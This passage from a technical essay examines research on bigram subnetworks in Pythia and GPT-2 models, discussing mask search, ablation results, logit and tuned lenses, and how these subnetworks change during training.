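A mask search therefore shares a known problem with probes, the small models that researchers train to read a property out of a network. A powerful enough probe can learn the property itself, and researchers may then mistake it for something they found in the network. A mask search adjusts hundreds of millions of numbers to lower a loss, and it differs from ordinary training only in adjusting a mask instead of the weights. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes mask search as a training method that improves a finished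 language model by learning a binary mask over its weights with the usual language modelling loss.

Masking can also find working subnetworks in untrained networks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes subnetworks of random networks that classify small photographs. As the random networks get wider and deeper, these subnetworks match a network with trained weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found such subnetworks for translation. They repeated one random transformer layer with a different mask each time. On a standard English-to-German test, the masked model scored 17.3 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 27.5 for a trained transformer. Trained embeddings raised the score to 20.4, and a random layer twice as wide raised it further, to 25.2.

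There is a mathematical reason for this. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, build on a theorem about two random matrices with a simple non-linear function between them, which is also the basic shape of an MLP layer. If the hidden part is wide enough, then with high probability some mask makes the pair approximate any given matrix $W$ of limited size. The width it needs is

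$$n \ge C\, d_1 \log\frac{2 d_1 d_2}{\epsilon}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the dimensions of the input and output, ε is the permitted error and $C$ is an unspecified constant.

The proof relies on subset sums. Each entry of $W$ is approximated by a sum of random products, one for each hidden unit, and the mask decides which products to include. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, and one of these will usually add up to something very close to the target. Each additional number doubles the number of subsets, so the error falls exponentially with width. $W$ can be the lookup table from current to next tokens, which Bietti and colleagues wrote as a single matrix. A wide enough random MLP layer therefore contains a bigram predictor, provided the embeddings keep tokens apart. Otsuka and colleagues extend the result to attention and to whole transformers without normalisation layers.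 These theorems prove only that a good mask exists. Chang and Bergen's random-layer results show that gradient descent can find one in a network of ordinary width.

Bigram prediction is an especially easy target for this kind of search because it needs no context. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) searched for subnetworks of BERT that do linguistic tasks, and used similar controls. For labelling parts of speech, which depends mostly on the word itself, accuracy was 93.4% in the trained model and 87.5% in a model with trained embeddings but random layers. For working out which words in a sentence depend on which, a task that requires combining words, random layers lowered the score from 86.9 to 54.3.

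A harsher test is to search for a circuit for behaviour that the model has no reason to have learned. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, applies this test to the pruning method of Gao and colleagues, which also learns a mask by gradient descent but masks whole nodes instead of single weights. The ordinary task is to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the nonsense version, the right answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with around 10 for the ordinary task.

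The search had built a behaviour from parts trained for something else, but it needed about three times as many. A subnetwork's size is therefore informative even when its accuracy isn't. All the controls set λ to 0, so their random subnetworks probably contain about half the weights, or 400 million in Pythia 1B. They don't show whether random layers also contain a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights that works with trained embeddings.

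Sparsity greatly reduces how much information a mask can encode. A mask that keeps half of 805 million weights can encode about 805 million bits, while one that keeps only 1.4 million weights can encode at most about 15 million. Shen and colleagues found that their random transformers translated best with half the weights in place, where the number of possible masks is largest, and badly with very few. But 15 million bits is still nearly 300 per token for a vocabulary of 50,000, so a sparse mask could also hold a good deal of bigram information. To help separate what the layers learned from what the mask learned, one could search for equally sparse subnetworks in random layers with trained embeddings, and for subnetworks of the trained model that reproduce a scrambled bigram table.

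Chang and Bergen themselves acknowledge that continuous sparsification might be too strong a probe. They answer that r is lower in fully random models, and that removing the subnetwork badly damages the trained model, while removing the same number of random weights hardly does. They add that a separate search for the best way to prune the model keeps many of the same weights. The lower r in random models is weak support, because giving those models trained embeddings closes the gap. The damage is much better evidence, because the search that found the subnetwork was not optimized to cause it, and an arbitrary set of weights that happened to reproduce a bigram table would be unlikely to matter so much to the model.

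Still, weights can be important to a model without serving the same purpose in it as they do alone. In one example from the LessWrong post, a node distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the original. In another, an attention head attended strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned model, which got the right answer by other means. The damage from removing the bigram subnetwork shows that the trained model relies on those weights, but not whether it uses them for bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction at some point in its computation.

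Layernorm is another reason for caution about the very small sizes. It divides each vector by a measure of its length. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that pruning leaves less in the residual stream, so the last layernorm magnifies whatever remains. A few nodes that each push slightly towards the right answer can then decide it, although in the full model their effect would be lost among many others. In that paper, circuits with the same loss were much larger when layernorm had to use the full model's scales. Bigram subnetworks also leave layernorm free to rescale. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights are enough when the rest are removed, but a bigram signal strong enough to show in the full model might need many more.

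### Why another search could find different weights

Chang and Bergen call a circuit complete if it includes every weight that can affect the behaviour after some set of other weights has been removed. This includes backups, which affect the behaviour only when the main mechanism is gone. Checking completeness would mean testing every possible removal, which is as infeasible as trying every subset. The penalty on mask values also makes completeness less likely. If two groups of weights can do the same job, keeping both incurs a larger penalty than keeping one, so the search tends to drop the duplicate. Chang and Bergen accordingly say that their subnetworks may be neither complete nor unique.

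Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that two very different circuits can perform a task equally well. They used GPT-2 and a standard test in which the model has to decide which of two people in a sentence receives something. They masked the connections between components rather than individual weights. After finding one set of connections that did the task, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing any of them. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 connections.

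Removing either set brought accuracy down to about 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Each set therefore passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity, even though the other can do the task without it. Removing the first set leaves nearly all of the second in place, but the second no longer works among the thousands of other connections that remain. This weakens the inference that weights are the mechanism because removing them breaks the model. That inference is somewhat safer for bigram subnetworks, because Chen and colleagues explicitly trained their masks to make the rest of the model fail, while Chang and Bergen did not.

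Chen and colleagues collected 20 such sets, and the more they found, the fewer connections all of them shared. They also found a set of three connections that did the task, but for each of the three there was a good alternative set that left it out. They argue that this is normal in large networks, where the number of possible subsets grows so fast that a single sparse solution would be surprising. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function.

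There may be fewer alternative subnetworks for bigram prediction than for choosing between two names. A bigram subnetwork has to give a suitable distribution over the whole vocabulary for each of tens of thousands of current tokens, and fewer sets of weights should do this by chance. A second search that penalizes overlap with the first subnetwork would show how different an alternative can be. One subnetwork is enough for Chang and Bergen's purpose. They want a small, well-understood base to which researchers can add other circuits one at a time, to see how each changes the predictions.

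## What bigram subnetworks do inside the full model

A bigram subnetwork, run alone, turns the current token into a prediction of the next one. The full model must make a similar conversion, because its residual stream starts as a vector for the current token and ends as one that encodes a prediction. Chang and Bergen looked for the layer where most of this change happens and checked whether the subnetwork reproduces that change. They also removed the subnetwork's weights to see how well the rest of the model could predict text.

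### The turn in the first layer

Chang and Bergen ran each model on 128,000 tokens of web text and recorded the activations, the residual stream vectors that come out of each layer. For each layer they fitted two linear maps, one from its activations back to the token embeddings and one forward to the activations after the last layer. If each row of $X$ is an activation vector and each row of $Y$ is the vector it should map to, ridge regression finds the matrix $L$ that minimises

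$$\lVert XL - Y \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert L \rVert^2$$

with α set to 1. Without the second term, the penalty on large coefficients, the entries of $L$ would be unstable, because many dimensions of the activations rise and fall together.

The eigenvalues of $L$ then measure how far it rotates the activations. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, $a \pm bi$, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix scales vectors and turns them by the angle of $a + bi$. For example, the pair $1 \pm i$ corresponds to a turn of 45 degrees. Chang and Bergen ignore the scaling, since a feature keeps its direction when its vector gets longer, and take the median angle over all dimensions. The median is 0 degrees for a map that changes nothing and about 90 degrees for a large random matrix.

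In GPT-2 large, the first of 36 layers rotates the activations a median of 56.2 degrees away from the input. It also reduces the rotation to the output by about a third, from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, which leaves the activations closer to the output than to the input.

Bigram subnetworks make the same turn as the full model. In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the first layer raises the rotation to the input from 0 to 47.0 degrees and lowers the rotation to the output from 68.5 to 34.5. Chang and Bergen compared this with a random subnetwork that had the same number of weights in each part of each layer. The random subnetwork showed only a small effect, which they attributed to its size, 8.5% of the weights in the layers. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetwork reproduces the full model's turn less strongly, but still much better than a random one.

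The median angle only loosely measures how much a matrix turns vectors. A matrix that stretches one axis tenfold and leaves another unchanged has eigenvalue angles of zero, yet it turns a vector halfway between the two axes by 39 degrees. The random subnetwork is also a weak baseline because it has no task. Any subnetwork that predicts the next token must change the embedding into a prediction at some point, and the largest share of the bigram subnetwork's weights is in the first MLP layer. A subnetwork of random layers with trained embeddings would be a stronger baseline, since it can predict bigrams about as well. If it made the same turn, the turn would be little evidence of what the layers learned in training.

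### Similarity between layers

A second comparison uses a method from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. At each layer, one computes the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. The similarity of two layers with covariance matrices $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

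where the top is the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means that the matrices are the same apart from scale. A few outlier dimensions can dominate this number. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, Belrose and colleagues found two that first appear at layer 4, and only after removing them could they see that the layers drift apart gradually. Chang and Bergen likewise drop the strongest dimension.

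In the full Pythia 1B, the embeddings have low similarity to every later layer, and the later layers fall into groups with similar activations. The bigram subnetwork, with only 0.17% of the weights, reproduces the break after the embeddings and many of the groups. In a matched random subnetwork, nearly all similarities are close to 1, because so few weights barely change the activations from layer to layer.

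The break after the embeddings is another view of the turn in the first layer, so it adds little. The groups among later layers are more informative because bigram prediction does not obviously require them. They suggest that the subnetwork's few weights in later layers push activations in some of the same directions as the full model does.

### Removing the subnetwork

In the ablation test, Chang and Bergen set the bigram subnetwork's weights to zero, kept all the others and measured average surprisal on 1.2 million tokens of unseen web text. They did the same with a matched random subnetwork and with an "optimal" subnetwork, which is an attempt to find the best small version of the full model. The optimal subnetwork comes from the same kind of mask search as the bigram subnetwork, but the search targets the full model's output distribution instead of the bigram table.

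Removing the random subnetwork hardly changed surprisal. Removing the bigram subnetwork did about as much damage as removing the optimal one, and sometimes more. The optimal subnetworks had over five times as many weights as the bigram subnetworks in Pythia 1B and nearly seven times as many in GPT-2 large.

Removing the bigram subnetwork damages the output so severely that the model generally repeats a single frequent token. Given "This is a sentence that", the full GPT-2 large continued with "is not true" and some remarks about an imperfect world. With a random subnetwork removed, it wrote a fluent passage about the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union. With the bigram subnetwork removed, it produced only line breaks.

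The sampling method exaggerates this repetition. Chang and Bergen generated text at a temperature of 0.3, which raises every probability to the power of 1/0.3 before rescaling, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely. An ablated model that still gave sensible probabilities to many common tokens could therefore repeat one of them over and over. The rise in surprisal doesn't depend on temperature, so it is a better measure of the damage.

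### Overlap with optimal subnetworks

Chang and Bergen varied the sparsity penalty in their search for optimal subnetworks. When the penalty forced these subnetworks to be very small, their surprisals correlated more strongly with bigram surprisals than with those of the full model they were trained to match. Predicting bigrams is evidently one of the most effective ways to approximate a good language model with few weights.

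The optimal and bigram subnetworks also share many individual weights. In Pythia 1B, 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork lies inside the optimal one, which contains 0.93% of the weights. The overlap is about 524,000 weights, 15.3 times what chance would give. Chang and Bergen calculated the chance level separately for each part of each layer, which makes the comparison stricter because both searches favour the same parts. A single chance level across all the weights would give a ratio of about 41.

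| Model | Size of optimal subnetwork | Share of bigram subnetwork inside it | Share expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 13.3% | 61.4% | 16.1% | 3.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.93% | 38.0% | 2.5% | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 14.3% | 2.0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-2 small, replication | 1.8% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7% | 32.5% | 2.6% | 12.7 |

Pythia 160M's subnetworks are so large that even complete containment would give a ratio of only 6.2, so its low ratio does not mean a weak match.

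The overlap is evidence that the bigram subnetwork is not an arbitrary set of weights, but the two searches are not independent. They use the same algorithm, start from the same mask values and select from the same frozen weights. The sparse optimal subnetworks also make nearly bigram predictions, so the two searches look for similar subnetworks. Some overlap would therefore occur even if the full model used these weights for something else. Running both searches on random layers with trained embeddings would show how much overlap the method itself produces.

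### What the full model loses

The ablation shows that bigram subnetworks are necessary for reasonable next-token predictions of any kind. This is weaker than the ideal in Chang and Bergen's definition of necessity, where removing a circuit removes only that circuit's behaviour from the model.

For bigrams, one can write down what that subtraction would look like. If $c$ is the current token, the log-probability of the next token $w$ splits into two terms:

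$$\log P(w \mid \text{context}) = \log P(w \mid c) + \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{context})}{P(w \mid c)}$$

The first term is the bigram prediction, and the second is the correction to it based on the rest of the text. A model that had lost only its bigram knowledge would still make the correction. Three pages into the story about Mrs Quill, it would still raise the probability of "Quill" after "Mrs", because the correction there is very large. A model that prints only line breaks has lost the correction too.

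The most likely reason is that later layers depend on the same weights for their input. McDougall and colleagues found that later layers in GPT-2 small get their information about the current token from the output of the first MLP layer. If the bigram subnetwork's weights help write that information, removing them deprives every later layer of it. For example, an induction head can't attend to an earlier "Mrs" if the signal for "Mrs" is missing or corrupted.

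Removing very few weights can also cause severe damage. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) examines individual weights whose removal is critical in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Zeroing the largest weights is harmless in Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-1.5B, although Qwen's largest weights are bigger than those of the smaller OLMo. The OLMo weights are critical because the rest of the network has come to depend on them, not because they contain most of the model's information about English.

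Chang and Bergen's random control can't rule out that a few weights cause all the damage from removing the bigram subnetwork in their models. A random subnetwork with 0.1% of the weights would usually miss those few, so removing it would look harmless. Removing the bigram subnetwork piece by piece would show whether the damage builds up gradually or comes from a small part of the subnetwork.

A more precise test would identify which weights the model needs for each input. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) developed such a method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into pieces, each the product of a column and a row, that approximately sum to the original matrices. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token position. A piece counts as unnecessary at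 a position only if removing it along with any combination of the other unnecessary pieces leaves the output nearly the same. Braun and colleagues test this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

Of about 10,000 pieces in use, the model needs an average of 205 at any one position. The first layer has the most pieces, 3,709, but needs only 1.2% of them at a time, the smallest share of any layer. This would fit a layer that uses different weights for different tokens, much as a lookup table would, though the figures don't show that the pieces store bigrams. The labeling of pieces as unnecessary is also not fully reliable. When Braun and colleagues searched longer for damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces, they found some that changed the output drastically.

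Chang and Bergen's ablation removes the same set of weights for every token. Dividing the weights into smaller pieces would make it possible to remove only those that matter for predicting what follows "of". If predictions after "of" then lost their bigram part but still responded to context, the removed weights would be necessary for bigram prediction in the stricter sense.

### Reading predictions from early layers

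Chang and Bergen leave open whether the full model makes a bigram prediction in its early layers and then revises it. Researchers usually look for such a prediction by stopping the model early and converting the activations at that point into token probabilities.

The simplest tool for this is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the activations $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

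$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

This assumes that all later layers add nothing. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist saw the distribution jump towards the final output after the first layer and then approach it smoothly. The early guesses often looked like predictions made without any context, but just as often they were nonsense, such as "Garland". The current token had not vanished either, and often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands among some 50,000 tokens.

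The logit lens can miss a prediction because early layers may represent it in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read. Later layers would then have to rotate it into directions that the matrix does read. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the lens before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current token.

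Belrose and colleagues' own tool, the tuned lens, adds a linear map and a constant for each layer:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens's parameters, $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimize the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's final ones. The tuned lens predicts text much better than the logit lens. They also found that removing the directions in the activations that most affected the tuned lens's output tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

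However, a tuned lens can produce a bigram prediction that the model never made. A lens on the embeddings, before any layer has run, is limited in the same way as a transformer with no layers: it must give the same prediction $q$ after every occurrence of the current token $c$. The prediction with the lowest average KL divergence from the model's final outputs is their mean:

$$q(w \mid c) = \text{average of } P_{\text{model}}(w \mid \text{context}) \text{ over contexts ending in } c$$

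If the model's probabilities are accurate on average, this mean is the bigram probability. Suppose "the" follows "of" 60% of the time. Some contexts make "the" nearly certain and others make it unlikely, but a well-calibrated model will give it an average probability close to 0.6. Training therefore pushes the lens towards a bigram table, whether or not the model computes one. A linear map can't always reproduce that table, but the one Chang and Bergen fitted to Pythia 1B's embeddings came close. They conclude that the logit lens gives too many false negatives in early layers, while the tuned lens may give too many false positives.

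This problem affects more recent work on how predictions form across layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four models on Wikipedia text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the top guess after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% for the final predictions. The final prediction differed from almost 80% of those early guesses. Gupta and colleagues describe the model as guessing from corpus statistics and then refining the guess.

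They also checked whether the lens itself favours frequent tokens by retraining it with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. The token "the" was still the second most common early guess. This makes a simple training bias unlikely, but a lens that averages over contexts will still often put a frequent token first, because its input doesn't yet contain enough information to predict a rarer one. The experiment also can't separate unigram from bigram guesses, since "the" is the best guess after "of" under both. Separating them would require checking whether the lens's whole distribution changes with the current token as a bigram table's does.

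Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained similar lenses on eight newer models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the trained lens's top prediction matched the model's final prediction at roughly 28 to 33% of positions, while the logit lens's almost never did. The logit lens performed as well as the trained lenses only in about the last fifth of the layers. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that information about the next token is present from the start, in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

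A match rate of around 30% is about what one would expect from predictions based on the current token alone. Nguyen's rules with one token of context matched the top choice of two other transformers 24% and 30% of the time. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the lens may be recovering little more than bigrams at that depth. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. To show that the model uses an early bigram prediction, one would have to change that prediction inside the activations, for instance by making "the" less likely after "of", and check whether the final output changed in the same way.

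### Bigram neurons in many layers

Bigram computation looks less concentrated at the level of individual neurons than it does in the bigram subnetworks. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the MLP neurons of OPT, a family of transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron outputs exactly zero unless its input is positive, so it is easy to tell when it is active. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to particular tokens whatever comes before them. A neuron qualified if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens was present, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity.

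The largest OPT has 5,351 of these token detectors, spread over the first half of its layers. Many respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. Voita and colleagues multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' scores they raise. The "school" neuron raises the score of "district", and a "weather" neuron raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". Both are bigram predictions from the detected token. Over 80% of the detectors also lower the score of the token that triggers them, which helps remove information about the current token from the stream before the model predicts the next one.

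No layer of the largest OPT model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, and each layer covers mostly different tokens from the layers below it. Chang and Bergen point out that the change from current to next token happens much earlier in their own results. The models may explain part of the difference, since the largest OPT has 66 times as many parameters as the largest model in which Chang and Bergen searched for bigram subnetworks, and smaller OPT models have fewer token detectors. Voita and colleagues also use the unembedding matrix to infer what each neuron promotes, so their method has the same weakness in early layers as the logit lens.

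The two findings can also both be true of one model, since the sparsity penalty in the mask search tends to leave out redundant weights. The first layer could make a rough prediction for all tokens while later neurons sharpen it for some. Ablation wouldn't reveal those later neurons. For example, a "school" detector in the tenth layer can fire only if the residual stream still indicates that the current token is "school", so damaging that signal in the first layer would also stop the detector from firing.

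## How bigram subnetworks change over training

To see how bigram subnetworks change during training, Chang and Bergen repeated their mask search on 16 saved checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and on 21 of the GPT-2 small replication. The subnetworks lasted until the end of training but performed best early in it.

### A separate search at every checkpoint

Chang and Bergen started each search from scratch, without using masks found at earlier checkpoints. They searched every checkpoint with five values of the sparsity penalty λ (0, 1, 10, 100 and 500), for a total of 265 searches. Each search took roughly four to twelve hours on one graphics processor.

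The penalty controls a subnetwork's size only indirectly. In the finished Pythia 1B, λ = 100 left 1.4 million active parameters, but the same penalty may leave more or fewer at another checkpoint. A difference in the bigram surprisal correlation (r) between two checkpoints could then come from size alone. To compare like with like, Chang and Bergen fitted a power law at each checkpoint that predicts r from the number of active parameters. They then read off the value for 500,000, 1 million and 10 million parameters. A power law that levels off, as r does here, can have the form

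$$r(N) \approx a - b\,N^{-c}$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters, $a$ is the ceiling, and $b$ and $c$ determine how far small subnetworks fall below it. With $c$ = 0.5, for example, four times as many weights halve the distance to the ceiling.

The r values for different checkpoints are therefore read from fitted curves rather than measured on subnetworks with exactly 500,000 weights. Five subnetworks are few for fitting a curve, especially since the one with λ = 0 typically keeps about half of all weights, far from the sizes of interest. Each model was also trained only once, so the results don't show how much they would vary with another random seed.

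### The best point comes early

In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks came closest to bigram predictions around step 4,000, after about 8.4 billion tokens, or 3% of the training data. The full model's correlation with bigrams had peaked more than 2,000 steps earlier.

With 500,000 active parameters, the correlation (r) between the subnetwork's surprisal and bigram surprisal fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. Bigram surprisal therefore left about 16% of the variance in the subnetwork's surprisal unexplained at the end, up from about 10% at step 4,000. In Pythia 160M and the GPT-2 replication, the subnetworks' correlation with bigrams also declined, after peaking over a thousand steps later than the point at which the full model began to move away from bigrams.

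Getting r back to 0.949 in the finished Pythia 1B should take less than three times as many weights as at step 4,000. The finished model's sparse subnetwork has 1.4 million weights and an r of 0.959, so the number needed should be between 500,000 and 1.4 million. With no limit on size, the finished model still has a subnetwork with an r of 0.987. Chang and Bergen describe the change as decompression, meaning that the bigram predictor can still be found but takes more weights.

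The gap between the two peaks is harder to interpret. For more than two thousand steps, the full model's outputs moved away from bigrams while subnetworks of a given size got better at predicting them. Chang and Bergen infer that models keep learning bigrams after this becomes hard to see in their outputs. A possible explanation is that predictions from context were growing at the same time and hiding the bigram part. The timing of induction heads is consistent with this. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that these heads appear in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000.

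But better embeddings alone could have caused the improvement up to step 4,000. Each search used the embeddings from its own checkpoint, and in finished models, random layers with trained embeddings contain bigram subnetworks about as good as those in trained layers when subnetwork size is unlimited. Chang and Bergen suggest that the peak might mark when a model has fully "learned" bigrams, but it would not show whether that learning happened in the layers or the embeddings.

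### Where the weights are

The first MLP layer holds more of the bigram subnetwork than any other part of the model at every checkpoint, in all three models. This is true even at step 0, when the weights are random, so training can't be the original reason for the concentration. Chang and Bergen suggest that it may come from the transformer architecture combined with next-token prediction, perhaps because gradients are larger in earlier layers. Larger gradients would move the mask values there further from their starting point.

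The concentration may also result from Pythia's design, in which the first MLP layer receives only the current token. However, the concentration also appears in GPT-2, where attention comes before the first MLP layer. Whatever the cause, finding most of a bigram subnetwork in early layers is weak evidence of where training stored bigram information. Changes in the subnetwork's distribution across layers during training are more useful evidence.

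Later in training, the subnetworks spread to more layers and further into the attention layers. By the last checkpoint of Pythia 1B, 17.9% of the subnetwork's weights are in attention layers and 82.1% are in MLP layers. Attention layers contain a third of the weights that the mask covers, so their share of the subnetwork is still only about half of what random selection would give.

The attention value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on, contain 11.6% of the subnetwork's weights. Another 6.3% are in the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens the head attends to. Chang and Bergen find this split fairly intuitive, because predicting a bigram doesn't require information from earlier tokens. They suggest that the value and output matrices may store some bigram information, as other researchers have found them to store facts about named subjects.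 Another possibility they raise is that the subnetwork may need these matrices to fit the full model's general patterns of activation.

The location results compare subnetworks with the same penalty (λ = 100 in Pythia 1B) rather than the same size. If that penalty leaves more weights at later checkpoints, the larger size could explain some of the spread. Comparing locations in subnetworks of equal size would settle this.

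### "Less effective" and "less distinct"

Michaelov and colleagues write that bigram circuits persist over training but appear to become "less effective and less distinct in later stages". They are summarizing Chang and Bergen's results, which they cite, not reporting a second finding. They measured models' outputs and did not search the models' weights. The two papers also share an author, Benjamin Bergen.

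"Less effective" is accurate for subnetworks of a fixed size, and it matches the fall in r from 0.949 to 0.919 in Pythia 1B. The phrase would be misleading if it suggested that the finished model no longer contains a good bigram predictor, or that bigrams matter less to the model's predictions. The checkpoint searches measure how well a subnetwork works alone, not how much it contributes to the full model's output.

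The closest measures of "less distinct" are the 17.9% of weights in attention layers at the end of training and the wider spread across layers, but neither measures distinctness directly. A subnetwork could occupy all 16 layers of Pythia 1B and still be distinct if it did nothing except predict bigrams. Being confined to one layer wouldn't make a subnetwork distinct either, since it could share every weight with other functions.

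One way to measure distinctness in this stronger sense is to remove a circuit and check what else the model gets worse at. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) did this for six tasks in five language models. They compared the damage to each task from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, removing the task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage under their main method. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A similar comparison for bigram subnetworks at steps 4,000 and 143,000 would show whether they become less distinct in this sense.

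### Why it might take more weights later

Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly "exapts" the bigram subnetwork's weights for more nuanced predictions. The term comes from evolutionary biology and describes a trait taking on a new use, such as feathers that first kept animals warm and later helped them fly.

For example, suppose a weight of 0.8 in the first MLP layer helps give "the" the right probability after "of". Later training raises the weight to 1.1 because the change helps an attention head in a later layer find the noun before "of". In the full model, other weights can compensate for any side effect on the probability of "the". The mask, however, can only keep the weight at 1.1 or remove it. If it keeps the weight, the subnetwork gives "the" too high a probability, and the search has to include more weights to correct the error, which makes the bigram predictor larger.

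This explanation fits the finding that a finished model loses both its bigram predictions and its ability to use context when the subnetwork is removed. But Chang and Bergen report this experiment only for finished models. If reuse is the cause, removing subnetworks of equal size should damage context-based predictions more late in training than early. A model at step 4,000 makes fewer such predictions to begin with, so the test would need to measure damage relative to what each checkpoint could do before the removal.

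Changes in the embeddings could produce the same decline with no reuse in the layers. In finished models, the layers have to convert the information in the embeddings into a form that the unembedding matrix can use. If the embeddings at step 4,000 were closer to that form, the layers needed fewer weights to convert them. Checking this would take little compute, because measuring r for the embeddings alone at each checkpoint requires no mask search.

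A more direct test would swap embeddings between checkpoints, for example by putting those from step 4,000 into the finished model and searching again for a bigram subnetwork. But embeddings and layers train together, so a mismatched pair could do badly just because the layers were trained on features in different directions. Combining the same random layers with each checkpoint's embeddings would avoid this problem. If r still fell between step 4,000 and step 143,000 at a fixed subnetwork size, at least part of the decline would come from the embeddings.

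The decline might also reflect a general change in the network rather than anything specific to bigrams. Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features overlapping directions. As a model learns more, each weight may come to serve more functions, and every function may become harder to separate from the rest. Reuse in Chang and Bergen's sense concerns the weights that support bigram prediction, while this entanglement would affect the whole network. To distinguish the two explanations, one could search each checkpoint for subnetworks that perform some other simple behaviour, such as predicting tokens by overall frequency or following a scrambled bigram table. If those subnetworks also grew, the growth of the bigram subnetwork would be weak evidence about how models use bigrams.

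### Other circuits become smaller

While the bigram subnetwork grows, at least one other circuit in the same model shrinks over the same steps, which suggests that training doesn't make every function harder to isolate. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia 1B and ten copies of Pythia 410M choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia 1B learns to choose correctly early in training. It got 99.0% of test pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end.

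Yao and colleagues ranked the model's MLP neurons by their estimated contribution to this choice at the position of the subject, "keys". They then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons it takes to pass two tests:

- Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages must remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb.
- Replacing them with their activations from the matching sentence about one key must move the preference at least halfway towards "is".

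This took 555 neurons at step 2,000 and 31 at the end of training. The result depends somewhat on the threshold. When Yao and colleagues required 70% instead of half, the count for Pythia 1B rose again at the last checkpoint. In most of the 410M copies, though, the circuit also became much smaller after the model had learned the task.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes another circuit that becomes more compact. To recover 80% of the model's performance on one task, a search that adds components one at a time needed 24 components at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at step 143,000. Individual components also changed roles during training. One attention head in layer 7 helped early on, but by step 32,000 the model did better on the task without it. These role changes are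 not evidence about bigrams.

These results count against the idea that every function becomes harder to isolate, but the comparison with bigrams is not fair. The agreement neurons only have to distinguish singular from plural, and they work inside an intact model, where thousands of other neurons supply their input and use their output. A bigram subnetwork has to work alone and predict over the whole vocabulary. The agreement circuit is also measured in neurons rather than weights. Each MLP neuron in Pythia 1B has 4,096 weights, so 31 neurons have about 127,000.

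A fairer comparison would use Chang and Bergen's method to search for an agreement subnetwork at each checkpoint. Lepori and colleagues have already used the same kind of mask to find such subnetworks in a small BERT. If agreement subnetworks shrank while bigram subnetworks grew, the cause would have to be more specific than general entanglement.

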